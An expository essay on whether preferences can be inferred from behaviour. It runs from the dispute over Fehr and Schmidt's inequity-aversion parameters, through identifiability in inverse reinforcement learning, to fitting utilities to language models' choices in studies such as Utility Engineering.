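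The value 0.6 was Shaked's best evidence. If the largest *b* in the distribution had been 0.59, nobody would have met the condition for contributing when *m* is 0.4, and the explanation of the punishment game would have failed. A value above five-sixths would have weakened the prediction for the game with competing responders, because with six players a proposer with such a high *b* prefers to share equally with one of them. At 0.84, the predicted share of groups in which the proposer keeps everything falls from 83 to 50 per cent. The ultimatum data allowed any value from 0.5 to 1, but only values from 0.6 to about 0.83 worked in the other games.

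Fehr and Schmidt (2005) replied within a day or so in *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*, a title borrowed from Shaked. They said they had picked 0.6 because it seemed plausible. Someone with this *b* gives up a dollar if a poorer person gains at least 66 cents. At 0.8, she would do it for a gain of only 25 cents, which they considered extreme. They conceded that 0.6 was "just sufficient, but very tight" for the punishment game, but said they had not tried to hide this by changing the value afterwards.

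Their argument against very high values is reasonable, and it answers most of Shaked's complaint about competing responders. It doesn't explain why 0.6 is more plausible than 0.55, at which a person gives up a dollar so that someone else gains 82 cents. No outsider can know whether they had the punishment game in mind when they chose 0.6, but this matters little because the ultimatum data did not determine the number. The punishment results would be use-novel if 0.6 was chosen for its plausibility, but not if it was based on those results. Either way, a reader who accepts every ultimatum experiment could reasonably have expected the model to fail.

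Shaked went slightly too far, however, in saying that below 0.6 the theory "totally fails". Fehr and Schmidt's theorem gives conditions under which full contribution can last. If nobody meets those conditions, the theorem gives no reason to expect full contribution but doesn't rule it out. Even when the conditions hold, other outcomes are possible, including one where nobody contributes. Fehr and Schmidt argued that players would naturally settle on the outcome that is equal and best for all.

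### Which *a* goes with which *b*?

Shaked raised another problem with the punishment game. An enforcer must have both a high *a* and a high *b*. Ultimatum experiments show how *a* varies among responders and how *b* varies among proposers, but if each person plays only one role, the experiments don't show which values of *a* and *b* occur together in the same person. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that *a* and *b* were perfectly correlated, an assumption that Shaked found only in an appendix. They replied that the assumption seemed plausible and was simple.

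They could have offered a better defence, which is that their separate percentages for *a* and *b* allow only one pairing. In their model, *b* can never exceed *a*. In their distribution, 40 per cent of people have a *b* of 0.6 and exactly 40 per cent have an *a* at least that large, so these must be the same people. Everyone with *a* = 0 must also have *b* = 0.

The result therefore depends on the requirement, which Fehr and Schmidt supported with a study in which people ranked divisions of money and disliked being behind more than being ahead. Charness and Rabin estimated separate weights for players who were ahead and players who were behind. In this model, those weights correspond to a *b* of 0.42 and an *a* near zero, which indicates the opposite.

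The 61 per cent in the table depends heavily on how *a* and *b* are paired. It is the chance that a random group of four includes one person with *a* = 4 or at least two with *a* = 1. If *a* and *b* were unrelated, many of those people would lack the necessary *b*, and the same calculation would give 22 per cent. Ultimatum data of the kind Fehr and Schmidt used are consistent with either figure.

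One of Shaked's accusations was mistaken. He claimed that Fehr and Schmidt had misapplied their own theorem about how many free riders it takes to stop everyone else from contributing, and that the error affected about 22 per cent of the observations from games without punishment. The printed theorem did leave out a borderline case, but Fehr and Schmidt replied that this was a typing error and that their proof covered the case. They also say that Shaked dropped the point from his revised pamphlet.

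### Crude or accurate

In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt called the comparison across games "rather crude", said that it offered only rough evidence, and proposed new experiments to test the model properly. In *On Inequity Aversion* (2009), they repeated that many distributions would fit the ultimatum data and that they had never claimed to have found the only one. The original wording supports this, since they introduced "a simple discrete distribution" that they had "chosen".

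Shaked's complaint about how Fehr and Schmidt later described their work is harder to dismiss. In a 2003 survey, they wrote that their model "yields quantitatively accurate predictions" across many games with the distribution held constant. They defended this by saying that they had only two sentences to summarise the exercise, and that newer experiments had strengthened the evidence. A 2004 paper said that they had also calibrated the distribution on dictator games, in which one player decides how much to give, and had then applied it to gift-exchange games. As Shaked pointed out, the 1999 paper did neither. Fehr and Schmidt do not address this discrepancy in their replies.

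The 1999 paper showed that at least one set of parameters roughly agrees with all five games. This is informative, because a model could easily have failed to fit them all, but it is much closer to fitting five data sets together than to fitting one and predicting the other four. A reader who saw only the later summaries would think the parameters had passed a demanding carry-over test.

### A different distribution

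In three later papers on contracts and property rights, two of them with a co-author, Fehr and Schmidt replaced the four types with two. They assumed that 60 per cent of people had *a* = *b* = 0 and the other 40 per cent had *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.6. Binmore and Shaked accused them of changing the parameters whenever new data required it.

Fehr and Schmidt replied in 2009 that they had used the same two types in all three papers, although the experiments differed considerably. If they had wanted to fit each experiment, they would have done better with three separate distributions. They said they had simplified because the games had several stages and the players did not know one another's types. Even with two types, the analysis took up 10 to 20 pages of appendix in each paper. They also said they had checked at several points whether the results depended on the 60:40 split, and that two of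 the papers gave the original distribution in a footnote.

The numbers partly support them. Merging the two less fair-minded types in the 1999 distribution gives 60 per cent of the population, and merging the other two gives 40 per cent with an average *a* of 1.75, which rounds to 2. The average *a* over everyone falls only slightly, from 0.85 to 0.80. This looks like a simplification, with no sign that they tailored the types to a particular result.

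But the simplified distribution no longer describes the ultimatum game very well. It implies that only 40 per cent of responders would reject an offer of 20 per cent, compared with 70 per cent under the original distribution. A selfish proposer can now offer nothing and have a 60 per cent chance of keeping the whole sum, or offer 40 per cent and keep the rest for certain. He is indifferent because both options give him the same expected payoff, and if the selfish share of the population were 61 per cent, he would offer nothing. In real experiments, only about 3 per cent of offers are below 20 per cent. Someone who started from the ultimatum data would not have chosen this distribution, so any success it has with contracts does not confirm the 1999 values.

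Fehr and Schmidt agree that these experiments were not a test of their theory. They say that they used the model to interpret results they already had. In one experiment an employer could offer a "trust contract", paying a generous wage in advance and hoping for hard work, or a "bonus contract", promising an unenforceable bonus afterwards. The two-type model's averages for the bonus contract compare with the results as follows:

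| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 6.2 | 10.4 |
| Effort | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Wage | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Employers choosing a bonus contract | 100% | 87.8% |

Binmore and Shaked objected that the model also implies how many people should behave selfishly at each stage, and that if this proportion is wrong at one stage, nobody should use the model to explain the next. Fehr and Schmidt replied that by that standard every theory of social behaviour is false, because someone always departs from its predictions. They preferred to compare averages. They also acknowledged that many employers paid bonuses between zero and the amount that would equalise earnings, and that some treated the same effort differently from one round to the next. The model includes no type of person who does either.

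### Predictions that need no distribution

Fehr and Schmidt's best reply is that some of their predictions do not depend on the disputed parameters. When several proposers compete for one responder, the responder should get everything, whatever anyone's *a* and *b*. A proposer who loses earns nothing and sees others get the money. By bidding slightly more than the rest, she earns something and moves ahead of the other proposers. All of them therefore have a reason to outbid one another until nothing is left to bid. Since this holds for any parameter values, the prediction can't be a product of choosing the right ones.

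It therefore tests the form of the utility function, and the model's prediction held in four countries. If proposers had gone on sharing equally with the responder, Fehr and Schmidt could not have made the model fit by adjusting *a* or *b*. They say the same of their contracts experiment, where their theory implies that bonus contracts do better than trust contracts for every mixture of fair and selfish people.

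Shaked also objected that this prediction holds for every distribution only under the experimenters' rule that the responder could accept or reject the highest offer but not choose a lower one. If she could have chosen a lower offer, a responder with a *b* above 0.9 would have preferred an equal split with one of the nine proposers to taking everything. Fehr and Schmidt answered that many real auctions have this rule, and that in a later experiment without it, offers to the responder still rose sharply when a second proposer joined.

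Fehr and Schmidt also criticised Binmore and Shaked's preferred alternative, in which people bring social norms into the laboratory and the wording of the game determines which norm they follow. In the ultimatum game, any division of the money can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. A researcher who can pick the norm after seeing the result can therefore explain any division. This is a fair criticism of the norms account as it stood, but it does not explain where the value 0.6 came from.

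In a short rejoinder, also titled *Experimental Economics*, Binmore and Shaked claimed that the replies to their article had not challenged any matter of fact and had therefore conceded all of them. Leaving a claim unchallenged is poor evidence of agreeing with it, and Fehr and Schmidt had denied changing the parameters to accommodate new data. But the two sides do agree on the facts that matter most here: the ultimatum game does not fix *b* above one half, the punishment game requires a value of at least 0.6, and the contract papers use a different distribution.

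### Estimating the parameters again

The economists Catherine Eckel and Herbert Gintis wrote in defence of the model. In Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, they said it was remarkable that any set of parameters agreed with data from such a variety of games, however Fehr and Schmidt had arrived at it. For them, the critical question was whether the parameters would hold up on other data. They collected four studies that had estimated *a* and *b* again:

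| Source of the estimate | Average *a* | Average *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 distribution | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Dutch adults, ultimatum game | 1.89 | 0.80 |
| Dutch adults under 35 with higher education | 1.02 | −0.27 |
| Students bargaining, as proposers | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Students bargaining, as responders | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| Students in an investment problem | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Students stating what they would pay for equality | 0.95 | 0.34 |

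Eckel and Gintis concluded that most of these averages do not differ significantly from the original ones. But some of the estimates are so imprecise that almost no difference would be significant. The standard error for the *b* of 0.80 among Dutch adults is 0.92, so the estimate is compatible with any value from 0 to 1. The studies agree better on *a*, which was always significantly above zero, so they support the claim that people dislike being behind.

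The estimates of *b* for the students who bargained are a problem for the model. They are 0.66 for proposers and 0.12 for responders, with standard errors of 0.08 and 0.02, so chance can't plausibly account for the gap. Eckel and Gintis take the gap as confirmation that the situation affects how much inequality matters to people. If so, *b* is not a fixed feature of a person that a researcher can measure in one role and apply in another, which is how Fehr and Schmidt had used it.

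Eckel and Gintis point out that these studies estimate the parameters assuming the model is valid. Agreement between the estimates is evidence that the values are stable, but a good fit in each study is not. They also note that nobody had yet compared the full distribution of estimates, as opposed to the average, with the 1999 distribution.

Eckel and Gintis report one test that came closer to carrying the parameters over. Urs Fischbacher, Christina Fong and Ernst Fehr used the 1999 distribution, with decision errors added, to predict what happens when competition increases. The model correctly predicted the direction of every change. Its predicted amounts were accurate in most of the games, but not when responders competed. But Eckel and Gintis acknowledge that experiments designed as strict tests of the model have failed to support it.

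### Following the same people from game to game

All the comparisons in the 1999 paper were between different groups of people. A model can correctly predict that 40 per cent of players will contribute to a fund but be wrong about which players will. If the players it picked out were no more likely to contribute than anyone else, it would be right about only 52 players in every 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss.

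Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann tested for this in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences* (2011) by having the same people play several games. They took each person's *a* from the lowest ultimatum offer she would accept. For *b* they used a modified dictator game, in which she chose between keeping £20 while the other person got nothing and both of them getting £*z*, for different values of *z*. The unequal option is worth 20 − 20*b* to her and the equal one is worth *z*, so *b* can be calculated from the value of *z* at which she switches, even if *b* is above one half. This removed the ambiguity that Shaked had complained about.

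Blanco and her colleagues compared these values with what the same people did in other games, including a public-goods game and a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first. The model predicted aggregate behaviour fairly well and individual behaviour less well. They found no significant correlation between *a* and *b*, and a substantial minority of people had a *b* larger than their *a*, which the model forbids. These participants therefore did not show the pairing of values on which the 61 per cent depended.

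They suggested that the model captures different motives in different games, and that a person with one of these motives may lack the others. Someone may reject a low offer out of anger at the proposer and contribute to a common fund because she likes to see everyone do well. Both actions count as dislike of inequality in the formula, and a researcher who fitted it to each game separately would see nothing wrong.

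In 2009 Fehr and Schmidt called for a compact description of the types of people in a population, estimated from data. Adrian Bruhin, Ernst Fehr and Daniel Schunk provided one in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (2019). They had students in Zurich make a long series of choices between divisions of money, then repeat the exercise about three months later. Their model had separate weights on the other person's payoff for when the chooser was ahead and when she was behind, and terms for returning kind and unkind treatment. A statistical procedure sorted people into types that the researchers had not defined in advance.

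Bruhin and his colleagues found three types of people. Roughly 40 per cent were strongly altruistic, about half were moderately altruistic, and the remaining tenth strongly disliked having less than others but were otherwise selfish. The types were stable over three months. When the estimates were used to predict the same people's behaviour in other games, including trust games, separate parameters for each person did only slightly better than the three types.

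This is a much better result for carrying parameters over, but for a different set of parameters. No purely selfish type appeared, although Fehr and Schmidt's distributions had first put 30 per cent of people in that group and later 60 per cent. About nine people in ten belonged to types that put positive weight on the other person's money even when they were behind. In the 1999 formula that would mean a negative *a*, which Fehr and Schmidt had excluded. All three types valued the other's payoff more when ahead than when behind, so it was worth having separate parameters for the two situations. The types also came from a long series of choices between simple divisions, where the weights affect each choice directly and the researcher does not have to work out what players expect of one another.

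### Flexible models and new samples

In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022), Isaiah Andrews, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues used 44 samples of people's valuations of lotteries to compare standard economic models, such as prospect theory, with machine-learning methods that can fit almost any relationship between a lottery and its value.

The machine-learning methods predicted better when fitted and tested on different parts of the same sample, but the economic models generally did better when fitted on one sample and tested on another. A researcher who looked only at held-out data from the original sample would therefore have picked the methods that generally predicted less well in a new sample.

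These economic models have few parameters, which describe how people treat money and probability in general, so the models may fit less of what is peculiar to one sample. The result does not show that every simple value model generalises well, and all 44 samples concerned the same kind of task. To carry a weight over from an ultimatum game to a public-goods game, the researcher must also assume that the same motive drives behaviour in both.

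## Different values that predict the same choices

In Fehr and Schmidt's model of the ultimatum game, a proposer with *b* at 0.51 makes the same offer as one with *b* at 0.99, so a researcher couldn't tell them apart even after watching each play a thousand times. Unlike overfitting, this problem doesn't fade as the sample grows. Testing on held-out offers doesn't help either, because both values predict them equally well.

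Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. When *b* is above one half, it is identifiable from the modified dictator game that Blanco and her colleagues used, but not from ultimatum offers.

### Scale and noise

Under the logit rule, choice probabilities depend only on the product of precision and utility, so doubling every utility and halving the precision leaves them unchanged. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch derive a similar result: when an agent makes a series of decisions, its choices depend only on long-run value divided by noise.

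Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this ambiguity of scale unproblematic because rescaling an agent's utilities doesn't change its order of preference. That is right for a single agent, but the ambiguity can mislead a researcher who compares two. Suppose the coefficients on a person's own money and on a stranger's are 0.7 and 0.3 for one person, and 1.4 and 0.6 for another. The second person may care twice as much about money, whoever gets it, or may care as much as the first and choose with half the noise. The ratio between the coefficients is the same for both people, so the second person's higher coefficient on a stranger's money is not evidence of greater generosity.

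### Values and beliefs

A doctor who orders a test may dread missing an illness, or may simply think that the patient is probably ill. Let *p* be her probability that the patient is ill, *M* the cost to her of missing an illness and *F* the cost of testing a healthy patient. If correct decisions cost nothing, she minimises her expected loss by ordering the test when

$$p\,M > (1-p)\,F$$

The table shows two invented doctors who satisfy this inequality for different reasons.

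| | *p* | *M* | *F* | Expected loss without the test | Expected loss with the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 0.1 | 12 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Second doctor | 0.4 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The first doctor considers a missed illness 12 times as bad as a needless test, and the second considers it only twice as bad. Their expected losses are identical, so even with choice noise they order the test equally often, 57 per cent of the time at λ = 1. Observing their choices for more patients like this one would not tell the two doctors apart.

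A researcher who observed the doctors with different patients could tell them apart only by relying on an assumed shape for the noise in their choices. Suppose each patient has a symptom that multiplies the odds of illness by a factor on which both doctors agree. If neither doctor ever makes a mistake, both will order the test whenever that factor is above 0.75, so they will make the same choice for every patient. If they instead follow the logit rule at λ = 1 and the symptom multiplies the odds by 9, the first doctor will order the test 99.6 per cent of the time and the second 91 per cent.

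A better approach is to find out what the doctors believe. If the first doctor says that *p* is 0.1 and regularly orders the test, *M* must be more than nine times *F*. The researcher could also tell both doctors that exactly one in ten such patients is ill. Either method works only if the doctor acts on the probability she states or is told. The same condition applies to Yamin and colleagues' estimates for language models.

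### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as it can over a series of steps. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an agent's behaviour and infers a reward function that would account for it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where they characterised all the reward functions for which a given pattern of behaviour is optimal. A constant reward is always one of them, because any behaviour is optimal when every outcome is worth the same.

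Ng and Russell's remedy was to pick the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule excludes constant rewards, but the function it selects from those that fit the behaviour need not be the agent's own.

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that the constant-reward example has misled people into thinking rewards are never identifiable. Under the logit rule, an agent with a constant reward would choose completely at random, so any regular habit rules out a constant reward. Noise in the agent's choices helps identify its reward, because how often it picks an option shows how strongly it prefers that option.

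Other ambiguities remain even when choices are noisy. Suppose a courier can reach a depot by road or through a park. One reward function ignores the park. Another adds 5 points when she enters it and subtracts 5 when she leaves. She has to leave the park to reach the depot, so the points cancel on every route. Both functions therefore predict the same behaviour, and watching her for longer would not distinguish them. Researchers call this kind of change to a reward function potential shaping.

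For agents that apply the logit rule to long-run totals, Cao and colleagues prove that the reward functions consistent with a given pattern of behaviour are exactly those of the form

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,[v(s')]$$

Here π is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*, and *s′* is the situation that follows. The discount factor γ is the value now of a unit of reward one step later. The function *v* assigns a number to each situation, and the researcher can choose those numbers freely. With ten situations and four possible actions in each, the reward function consists of 40 numbers. Behaviour supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, and the values of *v* supply the other ten.

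*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous situations and actions. It also allows for events that never occur under the agent's behaviour, for which the reward could be anything.

Cao and colleagues argue that one popular family of methods in effect treats *v* as constant, which amounts to assuming that the agent ignores the future. This assumption yields a single answer, but it is a poor fit for a courier who is clearly heading to a destination.

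### Predicting behaviour in a changed environment

This doesn't matter to a researcher who only wants to predict what the courier will do in the same streets, but researchers also infer reward functions to predict behaviour after something changes. Suppose the depot starts accepting parcels at a kiosk inside the park, so the courier can finish there and keep the 5 points. The second reward function then predicts that she will favour the park, but the first does not.

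A change in how she values the future has a similar effect. If γ is 0.9 and she leaves the park one step after entering it, the penalty for leaving must be about 5.56 to cancel the 5 points. If γ falls to 0.5, the same penalty counts for only 2.78 when she enters, so the park becomes attractive.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for all the standard choice rules, no amount of behaviour in one environment guarantees a reward function that is right in another, even if the two environments are almost identical. Some reward functions that fit the first environment equally well are as far apart as possible in the second, by the paper's measure.

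For example, if the courier gained 5 million points on entering the park and lost them on leaving, she would behave as she does now. But a one in a thousand chance of finishing inside the park would be worth 5,000 points, which could outweigh everything else. The theorem is about the worst case, and a researcher who finds such a reward absurd can reasonably exclude it, but doing so relies on the researcher's own judgement about what couriers want.

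Restricting what the reward may depend on can also reduce the ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that such restrictions can only narrow the set of reward functions that fit, although some potential shaping remains possible in most environments.

Watching the agent in a second environment often works better. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two environments differ enough, or sometimes if only the discount factor differs, at most one reward function fits both sets of behaviour, apart from an added constant. The proof assumes the researcher knows how noisy the agent is. The second environment also lets her test the model, because if no reward function fits both sets of behaviour, something in the model is wrong. However, if the environments differ only slightly, small errors in measuring the behaviour can cause large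 errors in the inferred reward.

### A planner and a reward

So far we have assumed that the researcher knows how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what she could infer without knowing this. People forget things, misjudge risks and give in to temptation, so the best explanation of someone's behaviour may involve both what they want and the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

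Armstrong and Mindermann call whatever turns a reward function into behaviour a planner. In a value model, the planner is the choice rule. The researcher sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the planner and the reward from it. To make her task as easy as possible, they assume she already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so she has nothing left to learn by watching.

For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward is. The choices of the woman who divided money with a stranger are therefore compatible with any values, and the table gives some examples.

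| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Puts a weight of 0.3 on the stranger's money | Usually takes the option with the higher score |
| Nothing matters | Makes these choices regardless |
| One point for whatever she in fact does | Takes the most points available now |
| Minus one point for whatever she in fact does | Takes the fewest points available now |
| The first reward with every score negated | Usually takes the option with the lower score |

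Nobody would believe the explanations in the last four rows. The third is the trick used to describe a rolling stone as maximising utility. Armstrong and Mindermann spend most of their paper arguing that we can't exclude these explanations by the obvious method of preferring the simplest one.

Simplicity here means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns any such program into one for the behaviour. The shortest program for the behaviour is therefore at most slightly longer than the one for the simplest pair. A few more lines turn a program for the behaviour into one for the pair in the second, third or fourth row of the table, so these absurd pairs are among the simplest whatever the agent is like.

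The sensible pair is probably longer when the agent is a real person. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account of these buyers would have to specify how large the bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Two observers with the same record of behaviour might reasonably disagree about these details, so specifying them adds information that the behaviour does not contain. This part of the argument is informal, and Armstrong and Mindermann present its conclusion as a conjecture.

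It is also the part that applies least well to simple agents. If someone did follow the logit rule with a fixed weight, a program containing that rule and weight might be about the shortest description of her behaviour. The sensible pair would then be about as simple as the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity still would not select it.

The last row of the table doesn't depend on the conjecture. Negating both the planner and the reward takes almost no extra code, so a model of a person who competently pursues her values is about as simple as a model of one who incompetently pursues the opposite. Under the logit rule, this means changing the sign of λ and of every utility, which leaves all the probabilities the same. Researchers avoid the problem by requiring λ to be positive, which is sensible but doesn't follow from the data.

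A program's length also depends on the programming language, so someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their result holds in any reasonable language, meaning one in which operations such as negation are short. They admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

### Choosing between the explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that values are unknowable. People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that go beyond observation and simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. In practice, anyone inferring values from behaviour has to decide which assumptions to make and work out how much of the answer comes from them.

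Most researchers assume that the agent is roughly rational and that its mistakes are random. This assumption removes the absurd pairs, but the fitted model will also tend to count repeated mistakes as preferences. A person who misses the gym every week because she plans badly will look like someone who does not care about exercise.

Varied environments help less with this problem when the planner is unknown. An agent that has the negated reward and always picks the option that scores worst on it makes the same choices, in every environment, as a competent agent with the original reward.

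A third approach is to model the mistakes. Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead and hyperbolic discounting, which makes people most impatient about delays that are about to begin. Someone with this second bias may sincerely plan to save next month and then spend the money when the month comes. The method can separate a preference for saving from such lapses because it considers only a few specific kinds of error.

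Researchers can also try to learn a person's errors from data. They can observe how she falls short in tasks where they already know her goal, such as a game with a stated score, and then assume that she errs in the same way elsewhere. According to Skalse and Abate, Rohin Shah and colleagues learned the planner and the reward in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties. Even if those were solved, a pattern of errors learned in one task might not carry over to another, just as a weight might not.

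### Recovering a language model's training reward

Researchers cannot check the reward they infer for a person against the real one, but they can train a language model on a reward they have chosen and then see whether they can recover it. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) did this in *Insights from the Inverse* with two small Pythia models, which have 70 million and 410 million parameters.

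They first trained a reward model to recognise toxic comments and used reinforcement learning to make the language models produce fewer of them. They then fitted a new reward function to pairs of texts, one toxic and one not, to give the non-toxic text the higher score. The new function was a weighted sum of the numbers the original language model used to represent each text internally.

Joselowitz and colleagues report that the recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52 per cent for the larger. The results in their appendix imply lower accuracies. The smaller model's reward correctly classified only 50 per cent of toxic test sentences and 99.2 per cent of non-toxic ones, while the larger model's reward correctly classified 95.2 per cent of toxic sentences and 74.0 per cent of non-toxic ones. Half of the test sentences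 were toxic, so the overall accuracies would be about 75 and 85 per cent.

These scores measure agreement with human labels. Agreement with the reward used in training is a better test of recovery, and for the larger model it was 72 per cent. When Joselowitz and colleagues trained a fresh copy of that model on the recovered reward, the copy still behaved almost exactly like the original. On one standard set of prompts, the probability of toxic text was 22.29 per cent with the recovered reward and 22.16 per cent with the true one. This is a weak comparison, because the original training had barely reduced that probability from 23.65 per cent, but it illustrates how two rewards that often disagree can produce similar behaviour.

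Joselowitz and colleagues examined this ambiguity in the smaller model by saving the reward function after each of 60 rounds of fitting. They found eight that performed similarly well. Some gave large rewards to harmless sentences, while others mainly penalised toxic ones. They regard this variety as a strength, because a developer can choose the version that suits her purpose. That is reasonable if she wants a reward for training another model, but it doesn't help her learn what the first model was trained to do. All eight came from a single run with one set of features, so the full range of rewards that fit the model's behaviour is probably wider.

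When the original training had hardly changed the smaller model's toxicity, the method failed, as it should have, and the recovered reward labelled every sentence non-toxic. But the researchers knew from the start that they were looking for toxicity and paired the texts accordingly, so the experiment does not show that the method would uncover a reward nobody suspected.

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) applies the theory to language models trained to copy example texts. Under standard assumptions, the logarithm of the probability that such a model gives to each token (a word or part of one) equals a reward for that token plus a potential-shaping term. When these are summed over a complete answer, the shaping terms cancel except for one that depends only on the prompt. The probabilities can therefore show which of two answers to the same prompt has the higher total reward, but not which tokens the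 reward came from or how the rewards of answers to different prompts compare.

A second environment would be hard to arrange for a language model that only writes text, because each new token always has the same effect of making the text one token longer.

### A single answer from the wrong choice rule

A researcher who makes enough assumptions will get a single answer, but it may be wrong. Skalse and Abate work out which mistakes in assuming the logit rule are harmless. If she wants to rank every possible course of action correctly, she can be wrong only about the rule's precision parameter. If she only wants to know which course is best, the agent may depart from the rule in other ways, as long as it takes the best action more often than any other in every situation. Both guarantees generally fail if she is wrong about the discount factor or about what the agent's actions lead to.

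Again, these results concern what can be guaranteed for every possible reward, and the typical error may be much smaller. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong choice rule led to large errors that shrank as the rule became more accurate. They also cite Freedman and colleagues, who found that being wrong about which options the agent had was catastrophic in some cases.

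Suppose the woman's true weight on the stranger's money is 0.3 and λ is 1, but one time in five she takes the second option without reading the question. The researcher doesn't know this, and his first option is always the one that pays her more. He asks her each of two questions thousands of times.

| First or second option | Second option taken, when she reads | Second option taken, overall | Fitted model |
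|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2) or (9, 8) | 75.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| (10, 4) or (8, 7) | 37.8% | 50.2% | 50.2% |

The fitted model has *w* at 0.40 and λ at 0.76. These values match both frequencies exactly, and no other pair does, so the parameters are identifiable. But the model overstates her generosity by a third. It also ranks (8, 7) slightly above (10, 4), although she prefers (10, 4).

If the researcher had put the options in random order, he would have obtained a weight of 0.30 and a precision of 0.78. Her lapses would then have favoured neither option, and the model would have treated them as extra noise, which does little harm. A third question could also have exposed the problem, but he would have needed nearly a thousand answers to it. Offered (10, 3) or (7, 7), she would take the second option 43 per cent of the time, and the fitted model predicts 46 per cent.

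More answers to the original two questions would only make him more confident. The model would correctly predict how often each answer occurs, and the interval for *w* would narrow around 0.40.

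## What held-out accuracy shows about an AI's fitted utilities

A researcher can put thousands of questions to a language model in an afternoon, which makes eliciting preferences much faster than it is with people. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, elicited preferences from 23 language models and concluded that the larger ones have coherent values of their own. Their main evidence is that utilities fitted to some of a language model's choices correctly predict held-out choices. They also used the utilities to estimate particular values. For example, they estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o treats about ten American lives as worth one Japanese life.

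### From forced choices to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues began with 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, or an asteroid impact. They showed the language model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked for a one-letter answer saying which implied state of the world it would prefer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times in each order. They used the share of answers favouring an outcome as the probability that the model would choose it.

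Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about, so the researchers started with a random selection of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted utilities to the answers. They then added pairs of outcomes that had close fitted utilities and had appeared in few comparisons, fitted again, and repeated this for several rounds.

What they fitted is a version of Thurstone's random utility model. Each outcome's utility follows a bell curve with its own mean and variance, and

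$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{v}}\right)$$

Here *d* is the mean of *x* minus the mean of *y*, and *v* is the sum of their variances. The function Φ turns a number into a probability, with 0 giving one half. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the probability of choosing the outcome with the higher mean is 0.84. If both variances are 2, it falls to 0.69. Because each outcome has its own variance, choice noise can differ between outcomes, whereas the logit rule uses a single precision for all of them.

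With 500 means and 500 variances, the model has 998 free parameters, because shifting or rescaling all the utilities changes no prediction. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) applies the procedure to another list of 500 items, with a budget of 12,500 comparisons. It fixes every item's variance at 1, which leaves 499 free parameters and about 25 comparisons per parameter. Fitting separate variances would roughly halve the number of comparisons per parameter. Ordinary overfitting should be modest at either ratio. Repeated answers to the same question don't improve the ratio, since they add little information about where an outcome ranks.

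### The accuracy, and why it isn't trivial

Mazeika and colleagues scored the utilities on held-out pairs, counting a prediction as correct if the language model more often chose the outcome with the higher mean utility. This accuracy rises steadily as language models become larger. They also looked for cycles, in which a language model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. For the largest language models, the probability of a cycle among three outcomes was below 1 per cent, whereas coin flips would produce one a quarter of the time.

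A later replication, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted utilities for 28 combinations of a language model and a type of outcome, with 136 to 168 outcomes in each. It held out 5 per cent of the pairs of outcomes in each combination (459 to 701 pairs), and accuracy on the held-out pairs was above 85 per cent for all 28 combinations.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense", and that these are more than biases repeated from the training data.

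Predicting held-out choices is a worthwhile test of fitted utilities because a language model could fail it. If the model had an arbitrary preference within each pair of outcomes, utilities fitted to some pairs would not help predict its choices on the rest. Even with only ten outcomes, very few of the possible patterns of choices fit a strict ranking. Some language models do badly on such tests. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, asked six small language models to choose between lotteries and tried about ten kinds of utility function on each. The best function predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices for one version of Llama but only 60 per cent for a version trained to reason at length. They warn that many earlier researchers interpreted fitted utilities without closely checking how well the utilities fitted the data.

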